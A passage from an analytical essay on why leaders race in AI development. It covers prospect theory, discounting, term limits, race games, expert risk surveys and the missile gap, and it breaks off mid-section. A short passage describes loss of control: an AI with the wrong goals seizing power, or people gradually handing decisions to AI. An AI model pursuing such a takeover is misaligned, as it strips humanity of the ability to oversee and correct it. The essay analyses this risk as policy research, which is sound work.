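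Other researchers have found politicians somewhat less prone to this tendency. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, report that Dutch members of parliament departed from standard decision theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but a little less than other people did. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians were less inclined than students to gamble to avoid a loss. *In a league of their own* finds little difference between Dutch local politicians and students. Politicians share the tendency, but nobody has established whether they have it more or less strongly than the people they represent.

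### When losing the race feels like a loss

A leader who thinks about AI in terms of losing the race might gamble as the legislators did. When House Speaker Mike Johnson warned about losing the American lead, he used that lead as the reference point. A pause then looks like a certain loss of something the country already has, which leaders might gamble on racing to avoid.

However, the gamble in the disease problem will probably end badly, while a leader may think racing will probably end well. Prospect theory makes opposite predictions for the two cases. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 figures, a two in three chance of 600 deaths feels about a fifth less bad than 400 certain deaths, so people gamble. But a 2% chance of losing 10,000 feels almost twice as bad as a certain loss of 200, although the average loss is the same, so people accept the certain loss. If a leader thinks racing carries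 a small risk of catastrophe, a loss frame alone should not make her race. She might still race if she ignores small risks altogether, as many players in the farm insurance game may have done.

The disease experiment is a better guide to a leader who expects to lose. Suppose she believes that her country will fall permanently behind unless it races, and that racing has a one in three chance of preventing this but will otherwise lead to an outcome 50% worse. The legislators faced an equivalent choice, and 80% of them gambled. A trailing country is more likely to be in this position than the leading one, unless its leaders have already accepted second place and see catching up as a gain.

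Linde and Vis found that votes seemed to matter more than policy in setting politicians' reference points. A president who is behind in the polls may therefore feel she is losing even while her country leads the AI race, and she may gamble on an AI launch to recover.

Politicians might accept a pause in AI development more readily if it is presented as a delayed gain rather than an immediate loss. In *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, Cronert and Nyman (2023) asked Swedish councillors in governing coalitions whether they would support a new power plant that was cleaner than the old one and worth more than it cost. Some read that the council would have to raise taxes or cut spending for a while, and on average they leaned against the plant. Others read that the council would have to postpone possible tax cuts and spending increases, and their support was 0.48 points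 higher on a scale from −2 to 2.

Similarly, a president could present a pause as getting next year's benefits from AI a year late rather than as giving up a lead. But wording may not fully explain the Swedish result. The councillors had a practical reason to prefer postponing a tax cut, since higher taxes force households to change their plans and a postponed cut does not.

### Money already spent

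In 2015, Sheffer and colleagues gave 382 legislators a problem about a government loan programme for small businesses. The government had invested $500 million and expected to recover all of it, but after five years it had recovered only $300 million in one version of the problem and $450 million in another. Officials wanted a further $100 million to help struggling borrowers and projected that this would recover both the whole shortfall and the new money. A larger share of legislators (84%) than citizens (71%) voted to extend the programme.

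Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to increase their commitment after sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. But legislators who believed the officials' projection had good reason to vote yes, because the projected gains far exceeded the new spending. If past losses were driving the decision, a larger shortfall should also have produced more support. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* instead report 81% support after a $200 million shortfall and 86% after a $50 million shortfall, a difference that could be due to chance.

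The politicians may simply have trusted official projections more than citizens did. If so, a president who has paid for new data centres might keep paying as long as the people running the programme promise it will succeed. The experiment gives less reason to think that higher past spending would make it harder for her to stop.

Politicians also tend to keep whatever policy is in place. Legislators had to choose between an economic plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and another with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The 3% plan was chosen by 69% of them when it was current policy, but by only about 34% when the 5% plan was. Citizens chose the current plan almost as often as legislators did (64% versus 67% of the time). A leader who inherits a race may thus keep racing partly because it is already under way, and one who inherits a pause might be just as slow to end it.

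### The price of a two-year wait

Sheffer and colleagues also measured how politicians weigh delay. Legislators chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger guaranteed sum in two years. The larger sum rose from $11 million to $12 million, $14 million, $17 million, $20 million and $25 million. On average, legislators first chose to wait when it reached $14.3 million, and citizens when it reached $14.6 million.

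The larger sum came 18 months later than the smaller one, so the legislators' average implies a yearly discount rate of

(14.3 / 10)^(1/1.5) − 1 ≈ 27%

The citizens' average implies an annual discount rate of about 29%. A government that used a 27% rate to plan flood defences would pay only about $9 million today to prevent $100 million of damage in ten years.

The legislators' true rate may well be lower, because the amounts on offer were widely spaced. A legislator who refused $12 million and accepted $14 million might have accepted any amount above $12 million. Her rate could be anywhere from 13% to 25%, but the calculation puts her at the top of that range. Legislators may also have had good reasons to want the centre sooner, since the public would get another 18 months' use out of it and building costs might rise.

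In their main analysis, Sheffer and colleagues excluded anyone who answered inconsistently. Someone who agrees to wait for $14 million but not for $17 million, for example, has probably misunderstood the question or lost interest in it. These exclusions reduced the sample from 300 legislators to 211 and from 3,083 citizens to 1,538, so the averages describe only people who answered consistently.

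The table shows how much a cost of 100 counts today at 27% and, for comparison, at 3%.

| Delay | Weight at 27% a year | Weight at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 62 | 94 |
| 5 years | 30 | 86 |
| 10 years | 9 | 74 |

In the earlier worked example, restraint was worth 200 and racing was worth 100. A leader with a 27% discount rate would switch to racing if the catastrophe came about three years after the race gain, while a leader with a 3% rate would switch only if it came more than 23 years after. Discounting favours racing only because the gain comes before the catastrophe.

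If she discounted everything at a fixed rate, her choice would stay the same if both stakes grew tenfold, because the rate takes the same percentage off a large loss as off a small one. But the political scientists Philip Streich and Jack Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, review evidence that people discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, and losses less steeply than gains. Both patterns would make a leader take a distant catastrophe more seriously than the community centre task implies. Larger stakes would also make the delay matter less to her, which favours restraint when the catastrophe would come after the gain.

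### Elections and beliefs about voters

Many political scientists blame elections for short-sighted policy. To test this, Sheffer and colleagues mentioned an election to some of the legislators in the community centre task. These legislators held out for $14.7 million on average, and the others for $14.0 million, a difference that could be due to chance. Legislators with insecure seats reacted less than those with safe seats, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of defeat made politicians impatient, although that difference could also be due to chance.

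Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians between 2020 and 2022, many of them more than once. The politicians had to choose between repairing and replacing an imaginary bridge in very poor condition. They could repair it within a few months, which would keep it open for another ten years, or replace it, which would disrupt traffic for five years but give the town a bridge that would last at least 60. In each year of the survey, most chose to replace it. Support for replacement fell by about 12 percentage points after the researchers rewrote the question to emphasise traffic jams and residents' frustration.

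Politicians close to an election chose the quick repair no more often than those with years to go, and individual politicians did not choose it more often as an election approached. Beliefs about voters made a much clearer difference. About 48% of politicians leaned towards the view that voters focus on the short term, and 35% towards the view that they focus on the long term. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge.

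Those beliefs may not cause the choices, since people who plan ahead may assume that voters do too. Canadian local politicians also usually win re-election, so an approaching vote may not worry them much. The researchers measured the time to an election in years, so they could have missed a change in politicians' choices in the last few weeks.

A president who expects voters to punish a pause in AI development might reject one as readily in her first month as in the month before an election. Legislators seem to underestimate the public's interest in preventing natural disasters. If they also underestimate its interest in preventing AI disasters, showing them good polling might change more decisions than giving them longer terms.

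Electoral competition may even encourage long-term spending. Cronert and Nyman asked Swedish councillors how a coalition anxious about re-election would adapt its policies. Few expected much change, but the councillors thought the coalition more likely to raise investment than to cut it. Cronert and Nyman had earlier found the same pattern in local spending from 1998 to 2018. As a governing coalition's re-election went from a certainty to a toss-up, investment rose by 0.2% to 0.25% of the local economy. A bridge or a park can win votes before it opens, because voters see the construction and some get jobs from it.

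Some councillors seem to avoid projects that show nothing before an election. Cronert and Nyman gave councillors a list of drawbacks to a proposed bicycle path and asked only how many would make them less likely to support it, so that nobody had to admit to a particular motive. For half the councillors, the list included an extra drawback, that work would not start until after the next election. The average count was higher in this group, by an amount suggesting that about 17% of councillors minded the delay. The effect was more than three times as large among councillors who thought their re-election was a toss-up as among those who felt certain of it. A pause in AI development is like the delayed path, because a leader has nothing to show for it on election day.

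### Why voters prefer early results

In *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) examined whether, and why, voters care less about policies whose benefits arrive late. They asked Americans about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system. The reform would modestly raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent much bigger tax rises and benefit cuts later. Some participants read that without the reform a crisis would arrive in five years, and others read that it would arrive in 40. Support was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was five years away, according to *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), by the same researchers.

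Delay reduced support only among people who had little trust in government, and the effect shrank when participants read an assurance that the government could easily carry out the reform. Simple impatience therefore did not explain the difference. People seem to have doubted that the benefits would ever arrive, because the forecasts might be wrong or later politicians might spend the money on something else. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), Jacobs and Matthews report that delay and distrust had the strongest effects when the question prompted people to consider what the reform would cost them personally.

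To support a pause in AI development, voters would have to believe that the danger was real and that neither the next government nor a rival country would make their sacrifice pointless. Asking them to think of their grandchildren would not help much if they already care about the future but doubt that the policy will work.

Uncertainty can make patient people look impatient. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model people who value the future as much as the present but can forecast it only roughly. They combine each forecast with their prior expectation, giving less weight to less precise forecasts. Suppose a leader initially expects no loss, and her advisers forecast a loss of 200. If she gives the forecast half the weight, she acts as though the loss were 100. If the event is further off, so the forecast is less precise and gets only a quarter of the weight, she acts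 as though the loss were 50. An observer would mistake her response to uncertainty for heavy discounting of the future.

Such a leader isn't underweighting the catastrophe in the strict sense if she has judged the forecast's reliability correctly. Unlike a merely impatient leader, she would change her decision if the forecasts improved.

A large enough benefit can also outweigh a long delay. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between policies that would save between 500 and 100,000 lives at different times. They preferred earlier benefits. Participants aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy when its benefits were 50 years away than when they were ten years away. But the number of lives mattered more than the date, and people tended to prefer a larger benefit later to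 a smaller one sooner. Support also didn't drop further just because the benefits would come after participants' own deaths.

Scale mattered far more to Barnfield's participants than to those in the study of birds and oil ponds, perhaps because they saw two numbers of lives together and could easily tell that one was much larger. A leader may likewise respond more to the size of a catastrophe if her advisers present it alongside the race gain in one briefing than if they present the two in separate meetings.

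### Leaders who will soon leave office

A discount rate gives outcomes less weight the later they occur, while a time horizon is the point beyond which a leader gives them no weight. Suppose racing creates a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, provided none has happened yet. The total risk over ten years is 9.6%, but a leader who has two years left in office and ignores everything afterwards counts only the 2% risk from those two years.

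The table shows the immediate risk that would worry a leader as much as those ten years of danger, for different ways of weighing the future.

| How the leader treats the ten years | Equivalent immediate risk |
|---|---|
| Counts every year fully | 9.6% |
| Discounts at 3% a year | 8.2% |
| Discounts at 27% a year | 3.3% |
| Ignores everything after two years | 2.0% |

A catastrophe ten years away can still influence a leader who discounts at 27%, if it is big enough compared with the race gain. However big it is, it has no influence on a leader who ignores anything more than two years away. She ignores distant gains too, so a decisive strategic advantage that takes five years to achieve is worth nothing to her, while a successful product launch next spring may be worth a lot.

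A leader with little time left may also find it harder to keep an agreement with a rival. Suppose two countries agree to slow down. Each country gets 3 in a year when both keep the agreement and 1 in a year when both race. A country that cheats gets 5 in the first year, after which both race. Cheating therefore gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year.

If a leader has five years left and discounts at 27%, the four later losses count as about 4.6, so she keeps the agreement. A leader with two years left faces only one later loss, which counts as about 1.6, so she cheats. She would cheat even at a discount rate of 3%, where the loss would count as just over 1.9. Streich and Levy show that this kind of cooperation is also harder to sustain if leaders discount the immediate future especially steeply, as people often do.

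Thinking further ahead wouldn't necessarily make a leader more cautious about AI. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that established powers often cooperate with rising ones because the benefits are immediate and the threat is distant. An American leader who looked further ahead might worry more about losing control of AI, but she might also worry more about a powerful China and race harder.

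*International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport, 2012) draws on psychological research suggesting that people judge distant plans mainly by whether they are desirable, and near ones more by whether they are practical. A leader might therefore sincerely support a pause three years from now, then decide when the time came that it couldn't be done.

Whether a term limit makes a leader more careful is hard to predict. A president who can't run again has no votes to gain from racing, and she can order an unpopular pause without risking reelection. But she may have left office by the time a disaster happens, and her successor can cancel the pause. A president who expects a second term has more reason to fear a disaster during it, but has to win an election first. Concern for her reputation could lead either president to consider consequences well beyond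 her time in office. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas list term limits among the conditions that researchers have yet to test in studies like theirs. A short term of office can't explain why the founder of an AI company races if he expects to run it for decades.

### Commitments that outlast a leader

Making a leader's decisions harder for her successors to undo can lead her to plan further ahead. Cronert and Nyman asked Swedish councillors which factors matter in decisions about major investments. The councillors put the most importance on wide support in the council and confidence that a new government would not reverse the decision, and less on noticeable benefits before the next election.

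A pause in AI development is also worth more if the next president is likely to continue it. Suppose a pause is worth 200 if it runs its full course, but half of that is lost if the next president cancels it. If she is as likely to cancel it as to continue it, its expected value is 150. If votes from both main parties raise the chance that she continues it to 90%, its expected value is 190.

Governments can also set money aside so that later politicians can't easily redirect it. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the money would go into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. Tan's proposal that AI developers leave a deposit with an independent party relies on the same idea.

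Voters also care who is in charge. Jacobs and Matthews found that voters were much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. Local governments are in no position to supervise AI laboratories or negotiate with China, so national governments may have to earn the trust that local ones already have.

Jacobs and Matthews also recommend simple policies, arguing that people have more confidence in plans they understand. They suggest that a carbon tax might win more trust than a complicated system for trading pollution permits. The equivalent for AI might be a law that delays the release of any system until it passes a published safety test, rather than a long review with many exceptions.

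Budget rules can protect long-term spending too. Swedish municipalities have to cover everyday spending from their income but may borrow to invest, which makes it harder to buy votes with a temporary increase in services. Cronert and Nyman also found that municipalities invested between 7% and 17% more in years after a surplus than in years after a deficit, depending on the comparison. A surplus lets politicians invest in the future without taking anything away from voters. A government that expected to need a pause in AI development could similarly build up a fund in advance to compensate the people who would lose out.

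These findings concern pensions, roads and power plants, where a government that makes a sacrifice can be fairly sure that its own citizens will benefit. A trust fund set up by the U.S. government would do little to reassure China's leaders. Lasting institutions can also preserve bad decisions. If a law guaranteed ten years of funding for a race to superintelligence, a later president who wanted to slow down would first have to get it repealed.

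## Whether race gains are surer and nearer than catastrophe costs

The gains from racing must be more certain than a catastrophe and come sooner for delay and uncertainty to explain why leaders race. Some gains meet this condition. A company can sell a better model next month, but global dominance might take decades or never come. Catastrophes also vary in timing and certainty. Criminals can already use AI to attack a hospital's computers, but someone would have to build a superintelligence before it could escape control.

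### What a lead adds to revenue

A chief executive who releases the best model in March can see new orders in April, and it is clear which company earned them. The penalty for slowing down can come even faster. In September 2026, the prospect of a slowdown pushed down Nvidia's shares.

The race gain is smaller and less certain than a company's total revenue, because it includes only the extra money the company earns by being ahead. Suppose a company would earn 100 a year with the best model and 70 with the second best. Its lead is worth 30 a year for as long as it lasts, so if a rival catches up in six months, the lead brings in only 15. The lead would be worth more if customers stayed with the company out of habit after the rival caught up.

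Catching up may be easier than leading. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that more data and computing power bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to reach it. A follower can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that rival states need only months to catch up.

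Short leads may not make states less likely to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states are most tempted to race when they are almost level, because a little corner-cutting can then decide who wins. Rapid catching up keeps them almost level, which lowers V, the value of winning, but can raise q, the amount by which racing improves the chance of winning. If V falls from 1,000 to 500 while q rises from 10 to 20 percentage points, the expected gain from racing, qV, is still 100.

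### Productivity gains that losers share

AI could make whole economies more productive, though nobody knows by how much. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. More than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster within five years. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

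Most of this gain would not depend on winning. If a Spanish hospital uses an American model to read its scans, Spain benefits without having raced. *Against racing to AGI* points out that there is no race for national income, because it has no finish line. Countries that came second would still get some of the benefit, so this gain adds less to V than its size suggests.

A president is also less likely than a chief executive to get credit for the gain. Higher productivity might reach voters years later as slightly cheaper services, after many companies and perhaps another president have contributed to it.

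### Military gains

Armed forces could use better AI to guide drones, plan operations or break into enemy networks without waiting for superintelligence. These gains are nearer than global dominance, but they may not give a country a large advantage. *Against racing to AGI* cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and thought it unlikely that countries would quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, an army still needs large numbers of its most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how much AI can speed up their manufacture.

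A leader may not know whether her country is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that officials can count planes and missiles but have only imprecise ways to measure AI, so two governments could enter a crisis each expecting to win. A government would also find it hard to take public credit for some military gains. It can parade missiles, but revealing how its AI breaks into foreign computers would help the owners defend them.

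### Whether anyone can win decisively

The largest possible gain from an AI race is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one country dominate all the others. People who expect such an advantage often imagine that the first country to cross some threshold would gain it. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that there may be no such threshold. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29, so arriving first would be worth little without a long lead.

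Rivals could prevent a long lead by stealing the leader's model. Observers generally place AI companies at two or three on a one-to-five scale of computer security, and stopping a determined state requires four or five. Companies are unlikely to close that gap within a few months. A rival that couldn't steal the model might sabotage or bomb the data centre.

The best reply from those who expect a lasting lead is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if nobody slows AI down. At that pace, a country six months ahead would lead by the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress. Its rival would make the same advances six months later, but that might be too late to resist. Better algorithms could drive this acceleration even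 if extra data and computing power brought diminishing returns. The leader might also use its AI to protect its models from theft.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would make the United States safer too. The country could use part of its lead to work on safety, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China not to attack first, and then to accept American rules or let itself be disarmed. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Even if the plan worked, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in America.

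The prospect of rapid AI self-improvement is a good reason to think a small lead could become a large one, but a weaker reason to think a government could keep that lead. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a country has a decisive advantage only while people there control the AI, and the faster AI improves itself, the harder it is to control. The months when a leading country is most likely to gain dominance would therefore also be among the most dangerous.

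### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They start with the usual view of the race, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, and then revise two of the payoffs.

| What the rival does | State holds back | State races, usual view | State races, revised view |
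|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | 0 | 2 | 1 |

They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because a shared race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. If development goes twice as fast, for example, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful.

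After these changes, racing is no better than restraint against a rival that holds back, but it is still better against a rival that races. The argument therefore depends on whether one state's restraint makes the other state more likely to hold back. Suppose China would race with 60% probability if the United States did. With the revised payoffs, the United States does better by holding back if doing so lowers that probability below 40%, whereas with the usual payoffs the probability would have to fall below about 7%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, and they take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

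They think China would respond to restraint, partly because neither country seems to them to be fully racing yet. Rendall and colleagues agree in their October 2026 paper. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that talk of a race could start one. Critics of a pause point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, whose plan for reaching superintelligence includes more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. A company's investment plan is weak evidence of the Chinese government's intentions, but it does show that there is planned AI development for a pause to stop.

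Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for a country that races: its rival could overtake it, the race could start a war, or both countries could lose control of AI. Since at most one country can win, each has to multiply the value of winning by its chance of winning before comparing the result with these dangers.

### Misuse and accidents

The most immediate risks of catastrophe come from criminals, terrorists and governments that use AI to do harm. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. They thought the chance would fall to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. But the study's definition of a catastrophe included any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion,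 and a severe hurricane can cost that much.

The winner of the race could also misuse AI, for instance to suppress opposition at home. In a survey reported in Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the typical AI expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

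AI can cause accidents without a hostile user. The same survey asked about an event caused by AI that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Combined with their 62% estimate, this implies roughly a 16% chance of one by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035. This danger is not especially remote for a chief executive hoping to profit from the next few releases.

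Blame is harder to predict. After a cyberattack, investigators may identify the criminals more easily than the AI model they used. After a power failure, the grid operator could blame the AI developer, and the developer could blame the way the operator installed the system. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for preventing harm, and thought users and the public were most exposed to it. They considered developers only moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Courts or voters might not share the experts' opinion about who ought to act.

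### War and loss of control

War could come before anybody builds a superintelligence. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would have a reason to attack while it still could, so a country might provoke a war by coming close to winning the race. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find the other's nuclear submarines, both might keep their missiles ready to launch at the first sign of an attack.

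Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely an attack is. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither would lightly attack the other over computers that looked harmless. Officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are also unlikely to start a war over it. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could be more dangerous than a deliberate plan to attack.

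Loss of control could be sudden, as when an AI with the wrong goals seizes power. It could also happen gradually, as companies and governments each hand over decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors, until people can no longer take back control. Any survivors of a sudden disaster might trace it to one laboratory, but nobody in particular would be to blame for a gradual one, because each decision might have been sensible by itself. Solving the technical problem of giving AI the right goals would not necessarily prevent gradual loss of control, misuse or war.

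### How likely experts think it is

In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published its December 2024 survey of AI researchers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer was a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Researchers probably favour round numbers, so the median could double without a large change of opinion.

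The sample may be unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, and it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less. A self-selected group can also give extreme answers. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of around 50% to a similar question before the discussion began.

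According to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He doubts that outsiders can learn much from a field that disagrees so widely. The disagreement matters to a leader's decision. Suppose her restraint would remove a fifth of the danger. At the median estimate of 10%, Δp is then 2 percentage points, as in the earlier worked example, and restraint is worth 200 against a race gain of 100. At 1%, restraint is worth 20, and at 25% it is worth 500. A leader can therefore find respectable researchers whose estimates justify whichever choice she already prefers.

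Forecasting Research asked for the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
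| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These numbers are much lower than the 21% that the other panel gave for weapons and cyberattacks by 2030, mostly because they are for the deaths of 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Forecasts can also be low because forecasters expect somebody to act. Some of Forecasting Research's participants expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything so deadly happened. A reader of Hanania's newsletter made the same point and concluded that nobody should use low forecasts as an argument against regulation.

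The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### Whether both stakes fall within one term

Researchers now expect AI to outperform people sooner than they used to. AI Impacts asks them when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one, as Portfolio reports. But when AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question in the latest survey, about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference.

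People inside the industry often expect much earlier dates. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying human-level AI was "probably three to five years away", which then meant around 2028 to 2030. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

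If superintelligence arrives in 2030, an American president who takes office in January 2029 could gain a decisive advantage or lose control of AI before her first term ends. Since both outcomes would come at about the same time, impatience would not lead her to weigh the gain more heavily than the loss. If she raced, it would have to be for another reason, such as a low estimate of the risk or a belief that her restraint would change nothing.

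If superintelligence arrives in 2042, she will have left office at least five years earlier, even after two terms. Companies would earn money from AI throughout her presidency, while any loss of control to superintelligence would happen under her successors. Politicians who discount the future as steeply as the legislators in the community centre experiment would barely consider that loss. Its delay could then explain much of a race for revenue or economic growth, but not a race for global dominance, since a decisive advantage would also have to wait until 2042.

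The danger could also come later than the technology. In Forecasting Research's rapid scenario, AI matches the best humans by 2030, but experts place only a tenth of the century's risk of mass death before then. A leader who accepted those figures could enjoy most of the early gains while most of the danger came after her term. Fast forecasts therefore rule out delay as an explanation only for leaders who also expect catastrophe soon.

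### The missile gap

Leaders can misjudge the stakes of a race as well as its dangers. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. In August 1958 American intelligence officials estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready in about 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

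By September 1961, American analysts had used spy satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers. The Soviet Union had about four. The United States was ahead, and the 1958 figure of 500 was more than 100 times too high. Analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and many officials treated that as a forecast of actual production.

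The Air Force gave some of the highest estimates, and it stood to receive many of the new American missiles. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies that would benefit from a race. Correcting the estimates in 1961 didn't stop the build-up, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

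American intelligence had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier, when it named mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, so a leader can't assume that every warning about a rival is exaggerated. A leader in 1961 could at least settle the matter by counting launchers in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre won't show how capable the AI inside it is.

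### The components side by side

The table sets out how certain each gain and cost is, when it might come, and who would get the credit or blame.

| Component | Certainty | Timing | Credit or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial revenue | High for sales, lower for what a lead adds | Months | Chief executive |
| Wider productivity | Some gain likely, size unknown, much of it available to losers | Years | Shared among many companies and governments |
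| Military use | Some gain likely, but relative strength hard to measure | Months to years | Government, though much may stay secret |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Doubtful, and possibly short-lived | After a long lead or rapid self-improvement | Leader in office, if people keep control |
| Misuse | Some harm very likely, catastrophe uncertain | Now onwards | Attacker, then perhaps the developer |
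| Accident | Serious accident plausible, larger catastrophe less likely | Now onwards | Disputed between operator and developer |
| War | No reliable estimate | Possibly before superintelligence exists | Attacker, though each side would blame the other |
| Loss of control | Expert estimates range from under 1% to far above 25% | A few years to many decades | One laboratory if sudden, nobody in particular if gradual |

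## Whether groups avert a shared loss when its threshold or date is unclear

Leaders don't know how much damage an AI catastrophe would do, how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, or when that might happen. Researchers have studied similar problems by having groups play games in which everyone loses money unless the group contributes enough.

### A game with a shared loss

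*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game for groups of six. Each player started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

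A group reaches exactly the target if everyone pays €2 in every round. Suppose four players do this while the other two pay nothing. After round five, the fund holds €40 instead of €60. The four can still save the group by paying €4 each in every remaining round. They would end up with €10 each, while the two free riders would each keep €40.

The four might instead pay €2 again in round six, hoping to shame the free riders into paying. The fund would then hold €48 and need another €72 in four rounds. The four could raise at most €64, so the group would fail unless a free rider started to pay.

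If the chance of loss is 90%, the four should rescue the group after round five, even though this is unfair. Each has €30 left and would keep €10 if all four paid for the rescue, but only €3 on average if the group failed.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the version with a 90% chance of loss as part of a study of inequality, reports that only about half of the original groups in that version reached the target. Most groups in the experiment as a whole failed.

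Groups facing a 10% chance of loss were better off on average if they ignored the target. A player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €36 when the chance of loss was 10%, €20 when it was 50%, and €4 when it was 90%. The failures at 90% are the ones that need explaining, because those groups would have kept more money on average by meeting the target.

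### Known and unknown thresholds

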